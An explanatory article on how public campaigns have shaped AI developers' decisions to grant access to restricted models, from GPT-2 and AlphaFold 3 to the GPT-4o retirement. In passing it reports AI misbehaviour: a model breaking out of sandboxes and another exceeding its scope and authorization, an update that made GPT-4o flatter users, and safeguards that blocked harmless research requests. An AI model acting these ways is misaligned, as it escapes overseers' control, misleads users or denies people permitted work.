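# How public pressure shapes AI developers' decisions to give individuals access to restricted models

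## What is a restricted AI model, and what can people ask for?

A restricted AI model is one that its developer has not released, offers only to selected users, has retired, or must withhold under a government order. "Model" here means the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. People without access to restricted models have pressed developers to grant it, and other people have pressed for tighter limits.

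In November 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released one model under two names. Anyone who signs up or pays can use Claude Fable 5.2, while Claude Mythos 5.2 goes mainly to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The two differ in their safeguards, the measures that block or monitor dangerous uses, so a person who asks for Mythos is asking Anthropic to lift some of those blocks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers (separate programs that screen requests) block most biology research, the writing of code that exploits software flaws, and penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weak points. A weaker Claude model answers those requests instead. Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, which makes it a much stronger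 tool for that work. Elsewhere the two hardly differ. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes to the safeguards.

### Forms of restriction

The tightest restriction is to keep a model inside the company. In October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model that outsiders could not use. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the company was working to release it responsibly but had given no date. Some internal models are not meant for release. Gizmodo quoted OpenAI as saying that one research prototype "was never intended for public release". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, complained in 2026 that the world's best AI capabilities are in undisclosed models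 that only company staff can use. A developer that keeps a model secret also avoids public pressure to release it, because people cannot campaign for access to a model they have never heard of.

A limited preview gives a small group of chosen partners access to a new model for a period that can be very short. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model would go to a limited set of organisations on launch day and to paying users over the following days. Anthropic's preview of the first Mythos model lasted longer, but a public version still arrived in less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). During that preview, Tanabe (2026) warned in *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?* that the supply of AI might split into two tiers.

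The developer picks the partners for a preview, whereas people can apply for vetted access, and the developer then checks their identity, their work and the security of their systems. Anthropic runs one vetted access programme for security teams and another for life scientists. OpenAI has Trusted Access for Cyber, which *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes as a middle position between a closed model and a public one, with identity checks for risky security work, a route for businesses, and an invitation-only track for researchers who need even more permissive tools.

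General release with safeguards comes next. The model no longer counts as restricted, but some of its abilities may stay out of reach. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards passed requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Safeguards can also change between versions. Help Net Security reported about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing.

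Retirement, the developer's withdrawal of an older model from its products, is different because the people who complain have already had access to the model. OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-known case. A government can also order a restriction that the developer does not want. On 12 June 2026, the United States barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for every customer to comply.

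### Why developers restrict, and which reasons a campaign can answer

Misuse is the reason developers give most prominently for restricting models like Mythos. The ability to find software flaws is dual-use, meaning it can serve both protection and harm, and Anthropic wrote in its June launch post that the same query can be useful from a security professional and dangerous from a criminal. A campaign can partly answer this concern by showing that a particular applicant or profession is trustworthy, or that the safeguards are stopping harmless work. But a large number of signatures is not evidence that general release would be safe. Campaigners have a firmer basis for argument when the developer has a safety framework, meaning published rules on which capabilities require which protections before release, because they can then argue about whether the developer has met its own condition.

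A restriction is harder to argue against when the reason for it is weak control over the model. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). An applicant's good character is irrelevant here, because a model that exceeds its instructions does so for honest users too. Better training and better test results would help.

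Developers are probably easiest to persuade when they restrict a model because of computing cost. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only the first two weeks, planning to charge separately after that until it had enough capacity to include the model again. Whether a company has enough capacity depends partly on whom it chooses to serve, and both loud demand and willingness to pay can influence that choice.

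Developers rarely restrict models for commercial secrecy alone. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) attributes the closed releases of that time to a mixture of commercial concerns and worries about misuse. Both motives are still present. Anthropic blocks requests that look like distillation, the training of a competing model on Claude's outputs, and says it does so because such copies could spread without safeguards. That reason may well be sincere, but the blocking also protects the business. Campaigners can offer confidentiality terms or ask for access that reveals little about how the model works, but they can't easily tell which motive they have to satisfy.

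When the law restricts access to a model, the developer cannot grant it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the June order, so complaints belonged with that department. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, RUSI, a British defence and security institute, considers the order alongside an executive order issued ten days earlier, which describes a voluntary arrangement for the US government to preview models before any other trusted partner. RUSI worries that decisions about access are moving out of open politics.

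### Structured access and the gradient of release

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) supplied the theory behind most of these arrangements. Structured access is a controlled, arm's-length interaction between a user and an AI system. The developer designs it to prevent the user from doing harm with the system or escaping the limits by altering or copying it. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. Some are built into the software, such as classifiers, and others are procedures, such as vetting or monitoring. Anthropic, for example, keeps 30 days of traffic on its Mythos models by default for safety monitoring. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from retraining the model to remove the limits, or building a similar model without them.

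A model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use. Shevlane compares access to the tool with a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Releasing part of the file can't limit use in the same way, because no amount of information allows only the good uses. Microsoft researchers tried a partial release with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were sometimes offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found replacement code online could use the model fully, and everyone else could not use it at all. Developers can make much finer distinctions when they keep the file and give people access to the tool. For example, business customers outside Anthropic's vetting programme for security teams can still have Mythos 5.2 scan their code for flaws, through a product called Claude Security.

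One objection to restricting access is that it concentrates power in the developer, which has a commercial interest in the outcome. Shevlane accepts the danger and replies that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. Shevlane also doubts that open publication spreads power as its supporters suppose, because it lets each user use the technology but gives them no say over what anyone else does with it. The second point seems right, but the first depends on somebody building the outside framework. Where nobody has, the defensive value of a closed model depends on the vendor's private decisions about who gets it, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* Public pressure is one of the few ways outsiders can influence those decisions.

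Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the usual choice between "open" and "closed" with six levels:

1. fully closed
2. staged release, in which the developer opens the system gradually
3. hosted access, through a simple interface to a model on the developer's servers
4. access through an API, a connection that lets other programs send requests to the model
5. downloadable
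6. fully open, with the training data and code as well

More open access makes outside research and auditing easier, but it also makes misuse harder to control. Developers can separately limit who may use a model, which is called gating, whether they offer it through hosted, API or downloadable access. Gating is more effective when the model stays on the developer's own servers, because people who have downloaded a model can share it with others.

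A campaign could win a model's release and still leave most of its supporters unable to use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model that is available from one that is accessible, meaning that people have the money, tools and skills to use it and that it does something useful for them, for instance in their own language. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was free to download, but running it took at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000 in total, or about $300,000 worth of chips at full precision, not counting servers. ChatGPT is a closed system, but anyone can operate it by typing, including people who intend harm. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) mentions an attacker who used it to work on plans for a vehicle bombing.

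### Five different demands

"Give us access" can mean any of five things, and they differ most in whether the developer can change its mind later.

| Demand | What the developer would have to do | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access for one person (individual access) | Open an account for a named applicant | Yes |
| Access for a class of people | Write a rule, such as "academic virologists", and admit whoever meets it | Yes, though the whole class loses out |
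| General release | Let in anyone who signs up or pays, usually with safeguards | Yes, at a high cost to customers |
| Open weights | Publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run it | No |
| Fewer safeguards | Let the model answer requests that it now blocks, for everyone or for some users | Yes |

When a developer gives one applicant special access, similar applicants tend to demand it too. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 essay on what outside safety researchers need, one participant suggested that organisations with special access might keep quiet about it because others would start pestering the developer for the same. Another thought this was a very poor reason to keep quiet, since developers can easily refuse or ignore such requests.

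People also confuse general release with fewer safeguards. The essay lists five causes of the gap between what a developer's staff can use and what outsiders can: models that are never released, delays, safeguards, price and usage limits, and the lack of fine-tuning (further training on the user's own tasks). Its author did not expect safeguards to matter much. Several people who replied disagreed, based on their own experience. One researcher called cybersecurity safeguards a "huge issue" for their work. Another, who did strategy research, said Fable blocked requests reasonably often when the task was only to review documents and think through problems. These are a few anecdotes from the model's first weeks, but general release had not given these people what they wanted.

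Open weights differ from other forms of access because nobody can recall them. Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can block a user, withdraw an ability or shut the model down. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic's *Newsroom* then announced its worldwide return for 1 July. Had the weights been public, the government's order might have stopped new downloads from sites that obeyed it, but every existing copy would have kept working. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but Solaiman records that they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

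A developer can revoke hosted access, but users keep the outputs they already have, and a competitor may have trained on them. A developer can still reasonably treat a request for an account as an experiment, but should treat a request for weights as permanent because releasing them is much harder to reverse.

### Who applies the pressure

- Ordinary users want to keep the models they rely on, and they want fewer blocks on new ones.
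- Security teams want the strongest flaw-finding tools before attackers have them.
- Scientists want models that can do their research. Mathematicians also want disclosure: Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory panel urged companies to reveal the model, prompts and computing power behind each result.
- Outside safety researchers want the same models that a developer's own staff use.
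- Journalists want to test developers' claims for themselves.
- Digital rights groups want fair rules. Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) asks who defines a "legitimate" user, and what happens to researchers outside Western institutions.
- Supporters of open weights want models that no company can withdraw.
- Politicians and officials want early access for their own governments and, in some cases, the power to keep others out.
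- Advocates of restriction want the most capable models to stay off the open internet. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would allow only hosted or similarly controlled access to them, with identity checks, logs and revocation, and would set a ceiling of capability above which nobody should build or deploy a system at all.

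## What happened in the first campaigns, before 2025?

Researchers led the first public attempts to open restricted models. In 2019 they objected to OpenAI's limits on the text generator GPT-2, and in 2024 to Google DeepMind's limits on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of biological molecules. Between those two disputes, Meta's restricted language model LLaMA leaked. All three developers later released more than they had at first, but there is good evidence that public pressure was the reason only in the case of AlphaFold 3.

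### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. OpenAI published a version about 8% of that size and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use the model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. The company called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. It knew that some researchers could rebuild the model, and hoped only to keep their number small at first and give the field time to discuss such models.

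*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reports that academic researchers reacted mostly badly to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. They complained that it was only a bigger version of an earlier model and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate hype. Howard took the danger more seriously than they did, but doubted that secrecy would contain it. Howard estimated that training a copy would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error, and would probably take another organisation at least a couple of months. The delay would give people time to prepare, but the cost would shut out small organisations, while a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily pay it. Howard did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

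In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang argued that OpenAI should release its full model. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, which society has to restrict, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop, which lose most of their power once everyone knows about them. Zhang asked OpenAI to commit to a release date if it still wanted a delay. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Zhang's argument also works better for fake news than for spam and abuse, which still reach people who know that a machine wrote them.

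OpenAI never set a date. In May, however, it announced a staged release, with time to study the effects of each larger version.

| 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had published | What others were doing |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI did not know how close other laboratories were |
| May | 355 million | The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model, Grover, and also held back its large versions |
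| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Two students had already published their own model of this size |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account of the process, describes staged release as the company's choice from the start. But the February announcement had promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) treated the May policy as a revision. So the critics may have won a path towards full release in May, though OpenAI did not credit them with it. OpenAI listed seven factors behind the May decision, including the likelihood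 that others would replicate the model, the views of experts and the strength of demand for beneficial uses. Such demand is different from the volume of complaints, though a company may find the two hard to tell apart.

OpenAI made agreements with four research institutions, including Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, to let them study the larger versions before release. Under the standard terms that Solaiman and colleagues summarise, a partner reported to OpenAI every four weeks, submitted each paper to it 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and accepted unlimited liability while OpenAI's own was limited. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate, and researchers working alone had no obvious way to get access.

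Others built their own copies of GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy and intended to publish it, but decided against it after discussions with other researchers. This was a small success for people who favoured restriction, although the public lost less than it seemed to at the time. Leahy reported in *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* that the copy was much worse than GPT-2. It scored 43.79 against GPT-2's 18.67 on a standard test of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better.

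Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published their replica of GPT-2 in August, in *OpenGPT-2*. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling had trained it with about $50,000 worth of computing, almost exactly what Howard had predicted. Its scores were similar to GPT-2's on most tests. The group argued that anyone determined could do the same, and that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model was slowing work on countermeasures more than replication.

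OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported. The company based its decision mainly on its partners' research and its own monitoring. People surveyed by Cornell gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI thought the difference small enough to favour release. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. Middlebury's research, however, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI noted that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its plan in order to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

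The replications probably mattered more than the complaints. Complaints began in February, but OpenAI still took nine months to release the model. In May, OpenAI acknowledged that replication was affecting its decisions, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy no longer worked once motivated people could reproduce the results. The two kinds of pressure were connected, though, since the Brown group replicated the model because OpenAI had withheld it.

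The charge of hype is harder to judge. OpenAI's staff found people on public forums discussing how to misuse GPT-2, blamed the media attention around the announcement, and saw the discussion decline by mid-May. Whatever OpenAI intended, its highly public refusal to release the model seems to have drawn the attention of some people interested in misusing it. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, later reflected that people who foresee AI risks are often right that they will come, but have a poor record of predicting when, how widely and how badly. By then, anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

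### The GPT-3 waitlist

OpenAI did not release the weights of its next model, GPT-3. In June 2020 it began giving approved applicants access through an API, which it said it chose partly so that it could cut off harmful uses. Tens of thousands of people applied, and some got access sooner by contacting employees directly. Flowrite (2020), a start-up planning an email-writing tool, emailed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and several colleagues, and took a photograph with an affectionate message on a flipchart to get the company's attention. It got access five days after applying. Farhan, in *How Did We Get Private Beta Access in GPT-3 Within 1 Day?*, reports similar success from emailing two employees, and lists tweets that tagged Brockman among the common tactics.

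These accounts come from people who got access, and nobody counted those who wrote to Brockman and heard nothing. Persistence or better timing may also explain some of the quick approvals. Garg, in *How to get access to OpenAI GPT-3 API?*, applied in July 2020 and heard nothing, but got access the day after reapplying in January. Still, Stuart, in *Broken Waitlist with GPT-3 needs Discussing*, had waited about eight months and complained that others had skipped ahead through connections, while a seller on the freelance site Fiverr was offering access for $395. The reply on OpenAI's forum was that the company did its best to be fair and that selling access broke its terms. OpenAI dropped the waitlist in November 2021, citing better safeguards.

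### LLaMA

Meta's release of LLaMA fell between publishing a model and hosting it. On 24 February 2023, Meta announced the model under a licence for non-commercial research. It said it would consider applications case by case from academics, industry laboratories, and people working with government or civil society organisations (Meta, 2023). Successful applicants could download the weights.

The files stayed private for a week. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that someone posted a link to them on the forum 4chan on 3 March, and that copies spread quickly. According to CyberScoop, someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's own page on the code-sharing site GitHub. A Meta spokesperson responded that the company shared such models so that researchers could help evaluate them. The vetting now did little to limit who could get the files, but having Meta's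 permission still mattered to any university or business that wanted to stay within the licence.

Politicians then pressed Meta from the opposite side. In June 2023, as part of a Senate subcommittee's work on AI, US senator Hawley wrote to ask the company how it had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse of a model now available without restraint (Hawley, 2023). In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, under a much broader licence that allowed most commercial use.

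Meta released the weights of Llama 2 despite the senators' questions. The leak had made it pointless to guard the first LLaMA, but Meta could have kept the new model's weights on its own servers, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. Meta had also described the original release as a step towards "democratizing access" to AI research, so it was already inclined towards openness. The leak may have made it easier for Meta to do what it wanted to do anyway.

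### AlphaFold 3

Biologists had good reason to expect DeepMind to release the code for AlphaFold 3, because it had published the code for AlphaFold 2 and they had built a great deal on it. The new model could also predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules. But when *Nature* published the paper on 8 May 2024, DeepMind released neither the code nor the weights. Scientists could use a web server for non-commercial work, but they were limited to ten predictions a day and could not test new drug-like molecules of their own. According to The Decoder (2024), Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI for science, said the company did not want to compromise the work of its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which was using the model to look for drugs.

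Within an hour, biologists were emailing each other to ask how DeepMind could make claims that nobody could test, Stephanie Wankowicz of the University of California, San Francisco, told Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News. Wankowicz and nine others wrote an open letter to *Nature*'s editors. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for the journal and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, argued that the lack of code had compromised peer review, that the server's limits prevented anyone from checking the main claims, and that the pseudocode (an outline of the program, provided instead of the code) would take months to turn into working software.

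After more than 500 scientists had signed the letter, Kohli and Max Jaderberg of Isomorphic Labs promised on X to release the model, including the weights, for academic use within six months. They made this promise within eight days of the paper's publication. The letter had over 650 signatures by 16 May and eventually more than 1,000.

DeepMind kept the promise with little time to spare, on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but academics had to submit a form to get the weights and wait two or three days for approval, according to *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024). People without an academic affiliation could not get the weights, according to a *Nature* news report quoted by Human Progress. The letter's signatories included employees of the drug companies Moderna, Genentech and GSK, so some of the people who had campaigned for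 the release could not use the weights, its most important part. DeepMind had satisfied most of the academics while still protecting Isomorphic's business.

### Why the journal's rules helped

*Nature* requires authors to make their code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications", according to its policy as quoted by Undark (2024). This gave the biologists an argument that Zhang had lacked in 2019. Zhang could appeal to OpenAI's history of openness, but OpenAI had broken no rules by announcing GPT-2 on its own website. The biologists accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but said that a paper with so little disclosure belonged on a company website. Their argument was that DeepMind should meet the same conditions as everyone else if it wanted the standing of a *Nature* paper, so they did not need to show that openness was good in general or that DeepMind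 owed them anything. They also linked to archived copies of the policies, dated three days after publication, so that the journal could not reword them without readers noticing.

*Nature* did not enforce the rule. Its editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal allowed exceptions and weighed matters such as biosecurity (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind protein*, 2024). This defence was awkward because Kohli had given a commercial reason for limiting access, and Undark could find no explicit statement from DeepMind that biosecurity was the reason. In an editorial on 22 May, *Nature* stood by its policies and invited readers' views on how to promote open science, according to MR Online. DeepMind had already given way by then. The rule therefore seems to have worked through embarrassment. It let critics make a specific charge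 of unequal treatment, backed by a peer reviewer, instead of a general complaint about corporate secrecy, and both the journal and the company had to explain themselves.

Critics can make such an argument only when a developer wants something from an institution that has rules. DeepMind could have avoided it by publishing a blog post, as OpenAI had done for its video generator Sora. Mathematicians could also appeal to the customs of their field when they pressed AI companies in 2026 to disclose how the companies' models had reached new results.

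### What the cases share, and what they leave open

The people who objected to the restrictions on GPT-2 and AlphaFold 3 did best where they could address the developer's reason for the restriction. OpenAI was worried about misuse, and nine months of monitoring and partners' tests gave it some grounds to worry less. DeepMind was worried that a competitor would use its model to find drugs, and a non-commercial licence addressed that concern. Both developers then released their models to a whole class of people. Only the GPT-3 waitlist shows individuals gaining access by attracting attention, and mostly they just got it sooner, since OpenAI later opened access to everyone in the countries it served.

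It is harder to tell whether the developers would have released the models anyway. With GPT-2, the complaints, the replications and OpenAI's own research all favoured release by November 2019, and outsiders can't separate their effects. LLaMA's weights were already public when Meta changed its licence. AlphaFold 3 is the clearest case because the promise came so quickly. No rival could have copied the model in eight days, and the open competitor OpenFold3 still didn't match its abilities in October 2025, when Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* described it. DeepMind may have intended an academic release eventually, given what it had done with AlphaFold 2, but the letter very probably brought it forward.

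These cases are also famous partly because the models eventually came out. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch recalled AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, whose code the company never released. Chess enthusiasts rebuilt it from the published description, and another reader thought their version had since overtaken the original. People who want a restricted model sometimes get a substitute without the developer changing its mind, and a list of successful campaigns would miss those cases.

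## Why did users win GPT-4o back in 2025 and lose it in 2026?

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and returned it to paying subscribers within days, after they protested. When it removed the model again in February 2026, it did not reverse its decision, although campaigners posted more than they had the first time. Far fewer people were using GPT-4o by then, which is probably the main reason the second campaign failed. But OpenAI's own choices had helped reduce that number, and lawsuits had made the model riskier to keep.

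OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which could handle text, images and speech, in May 2024. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Many users liked its warm, chatty manner, but in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had taken this manner too far, so that the model flattered users and agreed with them too easily.

### The reversal of August 2025

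On 7 August OpenAI launched GPT-5, and the older models disappeared from each ChatGPT account when it received the new one. OpenAI allowed "no deprecation period at all" (Willison, 2025) between announcing the withdrawal and carrying it out. At the launch presentation, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. In *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, one customer reported that OpenAI's support staff had promised in writing in June that no model would be removed when GPT-5 arrived. Outsiders can't check that claim.

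The software that chose which version of GPT-5 should answer a question also broke for several hours on the model's first day, which made GPT-5 look much less capable than it was. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) lists complaints about short replies and usage limits as well as the missing personality. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) classified posts on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum from 7 to 14 August and found that 552 (11.3%) objected to losing GPT-4o and control over the choice of model. Across the three main types of complaint that week, about 30% of posts involved emotional engagement with ChatGPT. Many of the others may have come from people who simply thought the product had got worse.

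On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took questions on Reddit and received many complaints. He replied "ok, we hear you all on 4o" and said the model would return for subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan. In a post on X, which Willison reproduced, Altman added that OpenAI would "watch usage as we think about how long to offer legacy models for". The model's survival therefore depended on usage from the start. When someone asked for another old model, GPT-4.1, Altman said it would return only if there was "enough demand" from Plus subscribers, according to Storyboard18's *'We hear you'* (2025).

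OpenAI restored GPT-4o over the next day or so, at first only for some accounts and only if users turned on a setting. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, linked the reversal to customers leaving. Free users, who had no subscription to cancel, did not get the model back.

On 12 August, OpenAI put GPT-4o in every paying user's model menu by default. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 and two other old models also returned. Altman then promised, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice," which campaigners later quoted against the company.

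Pressure almost certainly caused this reversal. Altman conceded a day after the removal, replying directly to people who were complaining, and OpenAI later confirmed that it had restored the model because of feedback from some Plus and Pro subscribers. But OpenAI had not promised to keep the model permanently.

### What users had won back

Subscribers soon found that choosing GPT-4o did not guarantee a reply from it. On 2 September OpenAI announced that it would route some sensitive conversations to a different model, whichever model the user had selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that the switch could happen mid-chat. The petition *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model* objected that rerouting took away the control OpenAI claimed to have restored. People who used GPT-4o for emotional support would have noticed the rerouting most, since emotional topics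 were one of the triggers.

By this time campaigners had gathered under the hashtag #keep4o. According to the movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), Altman said in a livestream on 29 October that there were "no plans to sunset 4o", and answered "Yes" when a user asked whether adults would get old models back without rerouting. If the quotations are accurate, subscribers had some reason to feel misled three months later, although "no plans" is weaker than a promise. Relations with OpenAI's staff were also poor. On 6 November an employee who posts as "roon" wrote, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon."

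### The retirement of February 2026

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's style. According to the company, their feedback had since shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI acknowledged that some people would find the loss frustrating.

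Altman had never said how long "plenty of notice" was. Fifteen days looks short beside other retirements, including some of OpenAI's own:

| Retirement | Notice |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT, June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 in ChatGPT, August 2026 | 90 days |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 models, October 2025 to April 2026 | 60 to 114 days |

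The June and August figures for OpenAI come from its release notes, and the Claude figures come from *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how software developers cope when a model they rely on disappears. The campaigners seem to be right on this point. The longer periods that followed may be a response to their complaints, but OpenAI has not linked the two. Organisations also got more time than individuals. OpenAI let business and education customers keep GPT-4o until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks.

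The largest petition, "Please Keep GPT-4o Available on ChatGPT", grew quickly after the announcement. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a history of the campaign by a Chinese technology outlet, dates the petition to April 2025, before the first removal, and says it passed 20,000 signatures only after January. GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026) put the count at 21,900 on 17 February. Change.org's topic page, *4o*, later showed 23,689, and by 11 October the count was 23,930. The often-quoted figure of about 22,000 therefore dates from around the retirement, and few people have signed since.

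The press release of 10 February set out three demands:

- restore GPT-4o in ChatGPT
- publish the weights of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, for text only
- issue a signed apology for false promises, for silent rerouting and for employees' mockery of users

Campaigners threatened to cancel subscriptions en masse if OpenAI did not meet their demands by the end of 12 February. When Altman appeared on a live podcast on 6 February, the host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman did not directly address the model's retirement, but said relationships with chatbots were now something "we got to worry about more".

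OpenAI retired the model on schedule. On 28 February more than 30 people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters with several hundred paper cranes. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for the weights of the March 2025 version, arguing that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cybersecurity, biology and autonomy. If OpenAI wouldn't release them, the coalition wanted a public promise not to delete the model. According to 量子位, OpenAI has never replied.

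Developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. But on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT, leaving one from November 2024 as the newest fixed version. The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o* reports that fans found what remained a poor substitute. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that GPT-4o will also leave the API on 14 January 2027.

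### Practical reliance and emotional attachment

People who relied on GPT-4o for work needed either time to adapt to another model or a stable version they could keep using. Those who regarded it as a companion might not accept any replacement. One user wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

That post comes from *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), the first detailed study of the protest. Two researchers read 1,482 English posts on X that used the #keep4o hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 13% expressed practical dependence, such as work routines built around GPT-4o, 27% expressed attachment to it, and another 59% fitted none of the study's categories. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they reflect a small group of active campaigners and can't show how GPT-4o's users felt in general.

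Wu covered a longer period, with 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts into categories. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. Only 11% mentioned personal support with work, study or daily life, or a shared history of working with the model. The exact percentages are provisional. One person recoded 200 posts as a check, and their codes' agreement with the majority verdict of five models ranged from moderate to good across the main reasons. Nobody has yet checked the categories for demands in the same way.

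Both studies found more attachment than practical reliance, but the two often went together. Nearly half of the posts that Lai counted as practical also expressed attachment. In Wu's data, 63% of the posts about personal support also mentioned trust or a relationship. One signer of the main petition called GPT-4o a "professional writing partner" that had made writing possible again after a spinal cord injury, and in the same comment called it a treasured family member. A longer notice period would have helped this person cope with losing a writing tool, but probably not with losing something they considered family.

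Anger about the lack of choice also motivated users. In Lai's sample, 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing a choice also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The share was 51.6% among posts with words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of those. The press release cites these numbers as proof that people whose agency OpenAI violates are twice as likely to join the resistance. Lai measured which words occurred together and says this does not establish a cause.

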